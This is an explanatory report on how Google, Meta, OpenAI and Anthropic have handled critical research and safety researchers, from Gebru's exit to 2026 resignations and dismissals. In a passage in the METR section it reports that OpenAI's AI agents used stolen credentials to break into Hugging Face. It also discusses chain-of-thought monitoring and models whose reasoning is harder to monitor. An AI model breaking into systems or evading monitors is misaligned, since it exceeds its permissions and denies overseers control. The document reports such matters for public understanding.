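Three weeks after Gebru left, Reuters revealed that Google had added another layer of review in June 2020 (*Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’*, Insurance Journal, 2020). Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations teams before working on any of dozens of topics, including China, the oil industry, religion, self-driving vehicles and bias in Google's own services. Reuters could not determine whether Gebru's paper went through this process, and Google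 declined to comment.

Reuters found at least three papers in which reviewers had asked authors not to show Google's technology in a bad light. One was about recommendation systems, which choose what to show users of services such as YouTube. A senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they should not hide from the real challenges. The draft raised concerns that such systems could spread disinformation and unfair results. The published version instead says the systems can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content". The authors also removed every reference to Google products. In another paper, authors toned down a mention of mistakes by Google Translate, according to a source.

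The best-documented case is a study showing that language models can repeat personal data and copyrighted text from their training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. Its authors and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails. Google's lawyers changed "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks", and made the authors delete references to Google technology and a finding about leaked copyrighted content. In February 2021 Nicholas Carlini, one of the authors, described the edits to hundreds of colleagues and called them "Big Brother stepping in", according to a Reuters report in BusinessLIVE, *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021).

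Google denied that its lawyers were trying to control the paper's tone and said they had corrected inaccurate legal terms. That could plausibly explain why they removed "breach", which has a specific legal meaning. It does not explain why "concerns" became "considerations", which is no more accurate, or why a finding was removed.

These cases do not show that Google blocked most critical research. Dean said its researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year. But that total could include many papers about fairness in general and very few about faults in products Google sells. One employee who knew the review process told Simonite that resistance grew as research got closer to search and advertising.

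### What Google changed

At a staff meeting in February 2021, Dean admitted that the sensitive topics review "is and was confusing". He asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research director, to clarify the rules. Google was already testing a questionnaire to assess each project's risks, and a manager said most papers would need no extra checks. Dean apologised for not handling Gebru's departure more sensitively. Google also linked senior executives' performance reviews to progress on diversity, which addressed part of her complaint about accountability.

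Google's response was a form of managed acceptance. The company acknowledged that the process was confusing and improved it, but kept control over publication. A source at the company told Simonite that future projects on sensitive or commercial subjects would need more input from lawyers and product teams. Clearer rules help researchers plan their work, but they can still give a product manager too much influence over a paper about the product.

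### Later disputes at Google and Meta

In 2021, Google researchers reported in *Nature* that their AI system could plan the layout of a computer chip in hours, as well as or better than human engineers. Another Google researcher, Satrajit Chatterjee, and several colleagues wrote a paper disputing this. Google refused to publish it and dismissed Chatterjee in March 2022, the *New York Times* reported that May. Google said that it had thoroughly checked the original paper, that the rebuttal did not meet its standards, and that Chatterjee was dismissed for cause. *Nature* later reviewed the original and in 2024 let it stand with an addendum. *Nature*'s decision supports Google's confidence in the first paper but does not show whether Google held both papers to the same standard.

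The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Current and former researchers described a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, a longer approval process, and reluctance to release findings that made Google's Gemini model look worse than its competitors. Google DeepMind replied that its updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish.

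An embargo has a sensible commercial purpose, since competitors have built products on methods Google published. OpenAI's GPT models, for example, use the transformer, a design Google researchers released in 2017. But commercial secrecy doesn't justify withholding a test in which Gemini performed badly, unless the paper also reveals how Google built the model. Six months is also long enough for a company to replace the model the researchers tested.

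Meta faced a more serious accusation in September 2025, over research on its virtual reality headsets. Two current and two former employees gave Congress documents that they said showed Meta's lawyers discouraging or altering research on harm to children. One former researcher, Jason Sattizahn, said a manager had ordered the deletion of an interview in which a boy in Germany described adults making sexual advances to his younger brother in virtual reality. Meta called the allegations a false narrative built from a few examples, and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, since 2022. As with Google's 200 papers, the number approved does not show what happened to the others. Deleting an interview would also do more damage than blocking a paper, because later researchers could not check the evidence.

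### OpenAI's economists

Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI in September 2025. In a farewell message he wrote that his team was torn between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which summarises a *WIRED* investigation. At least one other team member also left. Anonymous sources told *WIRED* that OpenAI had become more cautious about publishing research on job losses and preferred favourable findings, such as one that its AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

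OpenAI denied suppressing research and said it had expanded its economic work since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, in 2024. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company should discuss hard subjects but, because it also sells AI, had to "take agency for the outcomes". He may have meant only that OpenAI should help solve the problems it finds, but an economist with an unwelcome result could take it as a warning. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, who is known for damage control.

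Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI earlier, objected to such limits without alleging a cover-up. Fortune (2024) reported that the company was splitting up the AGI Readiness team, which he led, as he left. He wrote that so many people now reviewed OpenAI's work that it was "hard for me to publish on all the topics that are important to me". He also thought it reasonable for companies to set some limits on publishing, and had helped to write OpenAI's.

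OpenAI's publications since then give mixed evidence. In *The “How” and “Why”*, OpenAI's economic research team lists layoffs and disruption among its subjects. In April 2026 the company released *The AI jobs transition framework*, which estimates that 18 percent of US jobs face a relatively higher risk in the near term. The report is evidence against the idea that OpenAI refuses to discuss job losses. But it also suits the company, because the economists think reorganisation or growth is more likely than outright losses even in those jobs, according to Morningstar's *Even OpenAI's top economist thinks the AI job apocalypse is overstated*. They may be right, but readers would have more reason to trust the estimate if they knew that OpenAI would have been just as willing to publish a figure of 40 percent.

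In June 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a programme that lets selected outside economists use its data and tools. The company aims to produce "credible, independent evidence", but it chooses the projects and subjects them to "review processes". The announcement leaves open whether a review could stop an economist from publishing. If reviewers check only that nobody can identify individual users, the programme could be a useful test of the company's own findings.

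A company's frank warnings about AI do not prove that its research is independent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has often said that AI could automate much white-collar work. David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to obtain regulation that would favour it. A company can benefit from bad news about AI in general, so a better test of independence is whether it publishes bad news about its own products.

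### How to tell quality control from suppression

The most direct test of a company's review process is whether it applies the same rules to critical and favourable papers. If Google required Bender and her co-authors to cite recent work on saving energy, it should also have required papers praising BERT to cite recent work on the energy used to train it. An auditor could check this using a company's review records. Outside experts who did not know the company's decisions would grade the quality of past drafts, and the auditor would compare how often the company had refused or delayed critical and favourable drafts with the same grade.

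A company can apply equal rules to its researchers' papers without giving every paper the same number of reviewers. A claim that a product breaks privacy law creates a legal risk that a claim about its speed does not, so a lawyer may need to review it. The company should still ask for equally strong evidence for both claims.

Some signs that a reviewer is concerned about quality are visible without an audit. Such a reviewer can usually put the objection in writing, identify the sentence or figure that is wrong, and approve the paper once it is corrected. Gebru's managers did none of these things before ordering her to withdraw the paper. An edit that makes a claim more accurate is easier to defend than one that only makes it sound nicer. Timing matters less, because a reviewer can find a real mistake after a colleague has approved the paper. The company should then give the authors time to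 fix it.

Companies could make these checks easier by recording the review in the paper. Simonite reports that some founding editors of a new AI ethics journal proposed in April 2021 that industry researchers disclose who had vetted their work and how. A note saying that lawyers had requested changes to the conclusions would at least warn readers. It would not help with papers that a company refuses to release, so the company would also need to publish how many drafts it had blocked each year and why.

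## Why have safety researchers left OpenAI or been dismissed?

OpenAI has lost many of its safety researchers since a quarrel between its chief executive, Sam Altman, and one of its directors. Some resigned because they no longer trusted the company's leaders, and OpenAI dismissed others over how they handled information. The quarrel began with a research paper, as Google's dispute with Timnit Gebru did. OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit that aimed to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, for the benefit of humanity. It later set up a business to raise money, but the non-profit's board controlled that business and could dismiss the chief executive.

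### The board crisis of November 2023

In October 2023 Helen Toner, an OpenAI director who worked at a Georgetown University research centre, published a paper with two colleagues on how governments and companies can convince others that they mean what they say about AI. *Decoding Intentions* argued that a promise is more believable when whoever makes it stands to lose something by making or breaking it. One example was Anthropic, a competitor founded by former OpenAI staff, which had held back its chatbot until another company released a similar one. Toner and her co-authors wrote that this showed Anthropic was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that the release of ChatGPT seemed to have caused.

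Altman complained to Toner. According to the *New York Times*, he told colleagues that the paper could hurt OpenAI while the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating it, and that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight". Toner defended the paper as academic research. Altman had a point, since directors usually criticise a company in the boardroom and a regulator could have quoted her. But OpenAI's directors answered to the non-profit's mission, not to shareholders, so comparing the AI companies' caution was closely related to their job.

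On 17 November the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no examples. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Their support was probably sincere, but many also stood to make money from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days. Toner and Tasha McCauley left the board. So did Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted to dismiss Altman and then signed the employees' letter.

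A paper about safety seems to have deepened an existing distrust between Altman and the critics who later lost their board seats. In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner accused Altman of lying to other directors to push her out after the paper appeared, but she also said that the board was already seriously discussing his dismissal by then. Altman had said in March that he should have handled a director he believed was harming OpenAI "with more grace and care".

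OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm blamed a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Toner said Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because directors who don't believe what the chief executive tells them cannot oversee safety, even if no particular product worries them. Outsiders can't judge how WilmerHale weighed this because OpenAI did not release the full report.

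The crisis affected staff who had no part in it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later resigned from OpenAI, told Fortune (2024) that his concerns about the company's culture began before November 2023, but that the removal of three safety-focused directors helped him make up his mind.

### The Superalignment team and its computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. In its best-known experiment, a weaker model, at about the level of GPT-2, labeled the training examples for GPT-4, much as people might one day have to supervise an AI they could not fully check. On language tasks, the resulting model performed between the levels of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which was better than the weaker model but below GPT-4's full ability.

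Experiments like this need a lot of computing power, and OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of what it had "secured to date", which left the team's future share uncertain. Suppose OpenAI had secured 10,000 processors by July 2023, and the team's share was 2,000. If the company then expanded to 30,000, it could keep its promise by giving the team less than 7 percent of the new total. It also mattered whether the team would get its share every year or spread over four years.

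Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune* in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for processors. His sources were about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. One of them said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the figure, or whether most of the computing power might come in the fourth year. OpenAI could have argued that it had three years left to deliver, but it closed the team after ten months.

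Sutskever and Leike announced their departures within hours of each other in mid-May. Sutskever did not publicly criticize the company and said he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial", Fortune (2024) reported. Leike wrote on social media that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time, that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He soon joined Anthropic to do similar work.

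Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered Leike in a joint post, writing that making a new technology safe for the first time "isn't easy", according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). Altman had already said that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI said it would spread the team's work across its research groups under another co-founder, John Schulman, who left for Anthropic that August.

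This was managed acceptance, because OpenAI agreed that the work mattered. It may also have been right that alignment researchers do more good beside the people who build the models. But its response was unusually weak because the complaint was about computing power, and OpenAI did not promise any in the joint post or the reorganisation. Kokotajlo estimated in August 2024 that the number of people working on AGI safety at OpenAI had fallen from about 30 to 16. He could not say why each of them had left, and some may have gone for a better salary or a new company rather than in protest. He also described a "chilling effect" on research into the risks of AGI, and said that communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what OpenAI published. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

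### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, in April 2024, reportedly for leaking (Fortune, 2024). He gave his own account that June in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

Aschenbrenner said he wrote a memo in 2023 warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its most important secrets. After a serious security incident, he sent the memo to some of the directors, which annoyed the company's managers, and HR gave him a formal warning. OpenAI later told him it was dismissing him for a leak. By his account, the leak was a document of ideas about preparing for AGI, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after checking it for sensitive material. When he asked what was confidential in it, he said, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by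 2027 or 2028. He also said the company told him the security memo was a major reason it dismissed him instead of warning him again.

OpenAI denied that Aschenbrenner's security concerns had led to his departure and said it disagreed with many of his later claims about its work. The *New York Times* reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023, and that the company had not told the public. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built its models. The report shows that his concern was about a real problem, but does not explain why OpenAI dismissed him.

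Aschenbrenner and OpenAI agree that he sent a document to outsiders but disagree about whether it mattered. William Saunders's distinction between trade secrets and confidential information helps explain their disagreement. A planning date would not help a competitor copy a model, so Aschenbrenner could reasonably believe that he had removed everything sensitive. But if OpenAI's policy covered everything the company had not made public, sharing the date was still a breach. Managers could then use the policy to dismiss almost anyone who discussed their work with outsiders, and they would use it against only some of those people.

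### The exit agreements

Most people who left OpenAI at this time said little about why, partly because of the company's exit papers. In May 2024, three days after Leike resigned, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that these papers contained a non-disparagement agreement with no end date and forbade departing employees to mention the agreement.

OpenAI used employees' equity to get them to sign the agreement. It paid staff partly in units that entitled them to a share of its future profits. Departing employees would normally expect to keep their vested units, but OpenAI's documents required them to sign a general release within 60 days or lose them. The release contained the promise of silence. For many employees, the units were worth far more than several years' salary. Employees usually learned of the condition only when leaving, when it was too late to negotiate.

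Because Kokotajlo refused to sign, he could discuss the agreement in public. Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. *Vox* then published company documents that allowed OpenAI to cancel vested units, including incorporation papers from April 2023 that Altman had signed. He still may not have known about the provision, since executives sign long documents they have not read closely. But the threat could pressure employees to sign even if OpenAI never carried it out, because they could not know that it never would.

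Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. It removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released people from existing promises not to criticise it, except where the company had made the same promise to them. Confidentiality obligations stayed in place. OpenAI could also still decide who took part in the share sales where staff cashed in their units, until it said in June that it would treat current and former employees alike.

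This change was substantive and came much faster than any of the changes at Nike. Employees had been asking about the terms privately before the article appeared, so publicity seems to have prompted the change. It also helped that OpenAI did not have to delay a product or give the safety team any processors. The *Right to Warn* letter went further the next month.

### More teams close

OpenAI reorganised more of its safety work after Superalignment, starting in October 2024 with Miles Brundage's AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI.

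The Preparedness team, which assesses whether models could cause catastrophic harm, changed leaders twice in under a year. OpenAI moved its first head, Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning in July 2024, and his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had stepped down by April 2025. The company announced neither change publicly. A spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that several teams now shared the work, with different ones handling capabilities, evaluations and safety measures (*Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*). Dividing the work this way is plausible for a growing company, but it makes it harder to identify who should have stopped an unsafe release.

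In February 2026 OpenAI closed its seven-person mission alignment team, which it had created in 2024 to keep AGI development consistent with its founding purpose. Tech Brew (2026) reported that the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, said its research was "wrapping up" and became chief futurist. Unlike Leike, he did not accuse the company of neglecting the work, so this closure is weaker evidence of a dispute over safety.

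The same week, news emerged that OpenAI had fired Ryan Beiermeister, a policy executive who had opposed its plan to allow erotic conversations on ChatGPT. The company accused her of sex discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. Her opposition to the plan and her dismissal came close together, but the timing alone doesn't establish why she was fired.

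### METR and the Hugging Face break-in

After its AI agents used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. METR published a detailed report in late August.

OpenAI had let outsiders examine one of its most embarrassing failures and publish their findings within weeks. Such an investigation needs someone inside the company to explain its systems, find the right records and answer questions. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR. On 12 September, Altman publicly promised independent evaluators continuing access similar to that of employees.

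In early October, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

### What the three researchers did

Two of the three worked on ways of monitoring what AI models are thinking. Many recent models write out their reasoning in words, called the chain of thought, before they answer, and a person or another program can read it for signs that the model plans to cheat or deceive. It is useful only while it reflects what the model is doing, and a company could build a more capable model whose reasoning nobody can read. Korbak had investigated why the reasoning of OpenAI's newest models, the Astra class, had become harder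 to monitor. Balesni was trying to persuade several companies to promise not to make the problem worse.

Wang had co-led the programme that prepared safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use. She had also coined the term "pacing", which gave the *Pacing the Frontier* statement its name. According to the letter the three later published, 394 OpenAI employees signed the statement.

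| Researcher | Reason reported | The researchers' reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He says OpenAI told him, in person but not in writing, that it was because of how he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing |
| Wang | She says OpenAI told her it was because she had opened an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruitment and failed to remove it when she asked; she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes |
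| Balesni | He says OpenAI dismissed him for talking too much to outside safety organisations | Senior staff knew of his work with other companies, and he removed sensitive details before sharing documents |

The News International's *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid ‘suspicious’ exit claims* (2026) reports the reason OpenAI gave Balesni for his dismissal. In a post that Chan quoted, Balesni gave his own view that OpenAI had dismissed the researchers because they put safety ahead of its short-term business interests. OpenAI has records that could confirm what it told him, but his view of its motive is an inference about what its managers wanted.

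On 8 October the three published a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny being the source of a leak to *The Information*, a technology news site, about a model design that is harder to monitor. They argue that the leak damaged their own attempts to get companies to agree on limits. They also reject rumours about a memo shared at board level, and say OpenAI never asked them about it.

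Most of the letter concerns the staff who remain. The three write that what was normal in September had become grounds for dismissal in October, so nobody could tell what was allowed. They ask OpenAI to keep its promise to outside auditors, to stop making its models harder to monitor, and to write clear rules for working with other safety organisations. Written rules would also give OpenAI a much better answer the next time an employee says that everyone used to do the same thing.

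### OpenAI's account

OpenAI replied the next day that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It said "we have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns", according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). The company praised the three for speaking up and challenging ideas. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors, and agreed that the whole industry needed to keep models monitorable.

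OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations, but would not describe them. It did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that OpenAI suspected the three safety researchers it dismissed of leaking model designs to an outside expert through Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a room where executives met, so the company had recent reason to worry about spies. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had set messages to disappear in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety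 organisation.

Disappearing messages could conceal a leak, but many people use them for ordinary privacy, and safety researchers who expect spies to target them have more reason than most to do so. Once the messages are gone, neither OpenAI nor the researchers can use them to show whether there was a leak.

### What is agreed and what is disputed

Nobody disputes that OpenAI dismissed the three, that all three worked on safety, or that Korbak was its contact for METR. Wang accepts that she opened an executive's email, and the letter says that Balesni shared edited documents with people outside the company.

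The main factual dispute is over what information the three shared outside OpenAI. OpenAI says they broke clear policies on sensitive information, while they say they never gave its confidential information to anyone outside the company. Balesni's case resembles Aschenbrenner's two and a half years earlier. Both say they removed the sensitive parts of a document before sharing it, so the dispute may again depend on whether OpenAI's rules protected only technical secrets or everything that was not public.

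The letter weakens OpenAI's claim that its policies were clear but does not refute it. Korbak and his colleagues write that OpenAI was developing its policies for the METR investigation while the investigation was under way, so there may have been no rule yet to break. But OpenAI may have had older rules that still applied, and an employee who knows the rules are unsettled has good reason to ask before sending anything sensitive.

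The motive is also disputed. Applying the comparison Brian Martin recommends would mean looking at how OpenAI treated employees who broke the same rules but had not worked with outside critics. OpenAI's account would look stronger if it had dismissed a product engineer for using disappearing messages to discuss models with a friend at another company, and the researchers' account would look stronger if it had given the engineer a warning instead.

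On 29 October twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked Altman for some of this evidence in 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. An answer to that last question would identify other critics who had lost their jobs, but not employees who broke the same rules and weren't fired.

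Citing the *New York Times*, the lawmakers also wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the break-in that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings when it replied to an earlier letter from Casar in August. On the day of the second letter, OpenAI said that it had replayed the incident with new monitors, which raised an alarm more than 30 hours before the break-in. This somewhat supports the employees' warnings, although the people who built the new monitors already knew what had gone wrong.

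### Did OpenAI become more or less open?

OpenAI became more open in some ways between 2023 and 2026. In 2023 an employee who signed its standard exit papers could have lost a great deal of money by criticising the company. In 2026 three dismissed researchers published a four-page criticism within about a week, and OpenAI answered them in public. It also invited METR to investigate a serious failure and did not block its report. According to Casar's letter, OpenAI paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models after its security incidents, which is a bigger concession than Leike obtained.

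OpenAI chose METR, however, and can also choose the next evaluator and decide what that evaluator sees. The three researchers describe a less formal channel, in which employees talked to outside experts early, often and without a lawyer present, and could mention a problem before anyone had decided to commission a report on it. The researchers' dismissals make such conversations riskier, even if OpenAI had good grounds for each one, because the company refuses to describe the conduct it dismissed them for and their colleagues can't tell what to avoid.

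METR had already published its report and OpenAI was still negotiating with outside assessors, which weakens the argument that OpenAI dismissed Korbak in retaliation for METR's findings. A dismissal could still make the next contact more guarded. METR's investigators would then receive the documents they asked for, but might not hear about others they did not know existed.

OpenAI could answer most of the researchers' complaint without revealing its secrets. Its Safety and Security Committee, one of the bodies they wrote to, could have an independent reviewer read the evidence in confidence. The reviewer could then publish which rule each researcher broke, when the rule took effect, and what happened to other employees who broke it.

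## What happens when a company agrees with its critics?

OpenAI disputed its dismissed researchers' account within a day. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, instead responded with managed acceptance when one of its researchers resigned in September 2026 and accused it of gambling with people's lives. Several of its safety researchers said publicly that he was largely right, and its spokesperson defended the company's safeguards without denying the danger. But Anthropic kept control of the decision he objected to, which was to continue building more powerful models.

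### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, 27, announced on 8 September that he was leaving the industry after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, writing that "neither company is acting responsibly." He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model.

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that he accused the two companies of different failings. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Anthropic's staff, in his account, understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that no competitor would be as careful. If he was right, more warnings might help at OpenAI but not at Anthropic, where staff already believed them.

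Coxon thought the safety work at both companies was too weak for the pressure on it, but he did not call it fake, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems. According to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he feared that it would have to: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." His warning was therefore mostly a forecast, and he had worked at Anthropic for only four months.

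Coxon left Anthropic before the six months staff must stay for any equity to vest, so he had none in the company. This makes it hard to argue that he was exaggerating the power of its products to advertise them. He still owned equity in OpenAI, but he attacked OpenAI too, and a slowdown across the industry would probably lower the value of those shares.

### The colleagues who agreed with him

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that such a plan was not clearly on track. Solving alignment for superintelligence would mean making an AI far more capable than people do what its developers intend. Hubinger stressed that the risk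 from current models remained low, but he was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build ever more capable successors.

Samuel Marks, who leads another of Anthropic's safety teams, wrote in a personal capacity that the more senior employees were more worried. He added that researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". A third safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

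Hubinger's 10 percent estimate is a personal judgment that nobody can check against past cases, but it is similar to other researchers' estimates. Nolan compares it with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, whose typical answer was 5 percent for extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 percent when the question was about losing control of advanced AI. Hubinger's remark about the missing plan is stronger evidence, because he runs the team that would be expected to have one.

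### Mrinank Sharma's earlier warning

Mrinank Sharma, who worked on Anthropic's safeguards, had resigned seven months earlier, on 9 February 2026. In a letter to colleagues that he posted on X, he warned that "the world is in peril" from AI and also from "a whole series of interconnected crises", NE Herald's *'World in peril’* (2026) reported. Many commentators guessed from the letter that Anthropic had compromised on safety. Coxon's complaint about his former employers was much more specific.

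Sharma's post had about 1 million views in two days and Coxon's passed 100 million, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million. Lichtenberg suggests that the public was readier to listen in September because it had turned against data centres earlier in the year. He also mentions the "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for the way a claim comes to seem more plausible as people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread true and false claims equally well, so the size of Coxon's audience is weak evidence that he was right, and the agreement of colleagues who knew the work is stronger evidence.

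### What the company said

An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The company cited its tests for dangerous abilities and its responsible scaling policy, which sets out when it should slow development or strengthen safeguards. It also said the industry should adopt a "lawful, verifiable way to work together to pace how we release powerful models".

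Little of this addresses Coxon's main complaint, which is that nobody should be in this race. Anthropic could have the best safeguards in the industry and still be taking part in it. The spokesperson also talked about pacing releases, but Coxon was worried about what companies build, whether or not they release it.

Anthropic had also weakened its scaling policy. The Straits Times noted in *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) that the company had removed a pledge to stop developing its models if it failed to control their risks. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety". She thought its policies had always focused on future catastrophes and neglected harm from existing chatbots, including ordinary errors. Her criticism is more about AI ethics than AI safety, and Anthropic could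 agree with everything Hubinger wrote without answering it.

### The July letter

Coxon and Hubinger had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement of 28 July, six weeks before Coxon resigned. So had Leike, by then at Anthropic, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Of the 1,134 people who signed on the first day, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Of those 1,134, 267 withheld their names. By September there were more than 1,300 signatures. By a rough count using LinkedIn headcounts, about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Google.

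The signatories wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that the resulting systems could become too capable for anyone to understand or control. They turned to the US government because each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They did not ask any company to slow down yet, but they wanted a pause to be possible later. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause", according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

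OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. In Zadek's model, asking for rules that would bind the whole industry is a civil-stage activity, but an employer can also join this form of protest without changing its plans.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought the letter's careful wording was a strength, since people could sign without agreeing on how serious the danger was or when to act. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligence, thought the wording was too soft. He compared AI to a bridge whose engineers could not agree whether its chance of collapse was nearer 2 percent or 90 percent. He argued that the authorities would close such a bridge at once, and that nobody would begin a statement about it by praising how it might improve commutes.

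### Can one company slow down alone?

When a company believes the warnings but carries on, the usual defence is that stopping would hand the lead to someone less careful. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Suppose there are only two AI companies, A and B, and each must either slow down or race. The table gives invented scores for how good each outcome is for A. The scores for B are the same with the roles swapped.

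| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 7 | 1 |
| **A races** | 9 | 3 |

Company A does better by racing whatever B does. It scores 9 instead of 7 if B slows down, and 3 instead of 1 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and score 3, though both would have scored 7 by slowing down together. Each company gains by breaking a promise to slow down, so such a promise is worth little without a penalty for cheating.

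The scores change if a company that wins the race might lose control of what it built. Suppose racing while B slows down is worth only 5 to A. Then A does best by slowing down whenever B does, and neither company has a reason to cheat. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each company mainly needs proof that the other has slowed down, which is close to what the July signatories asked for. If the leaders of these companies share Hubinger's estimate, the assurance game probably describes their position better than the prisoner's dilemma.

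There is some evidence that restraint by one company achieves little. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that after Anthropic refused the US Defense Department on safety grounds, the department cut its use of Claude, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. US companies and officials also worry about Chinese developers, who are closing the gap with models that anyone can download.

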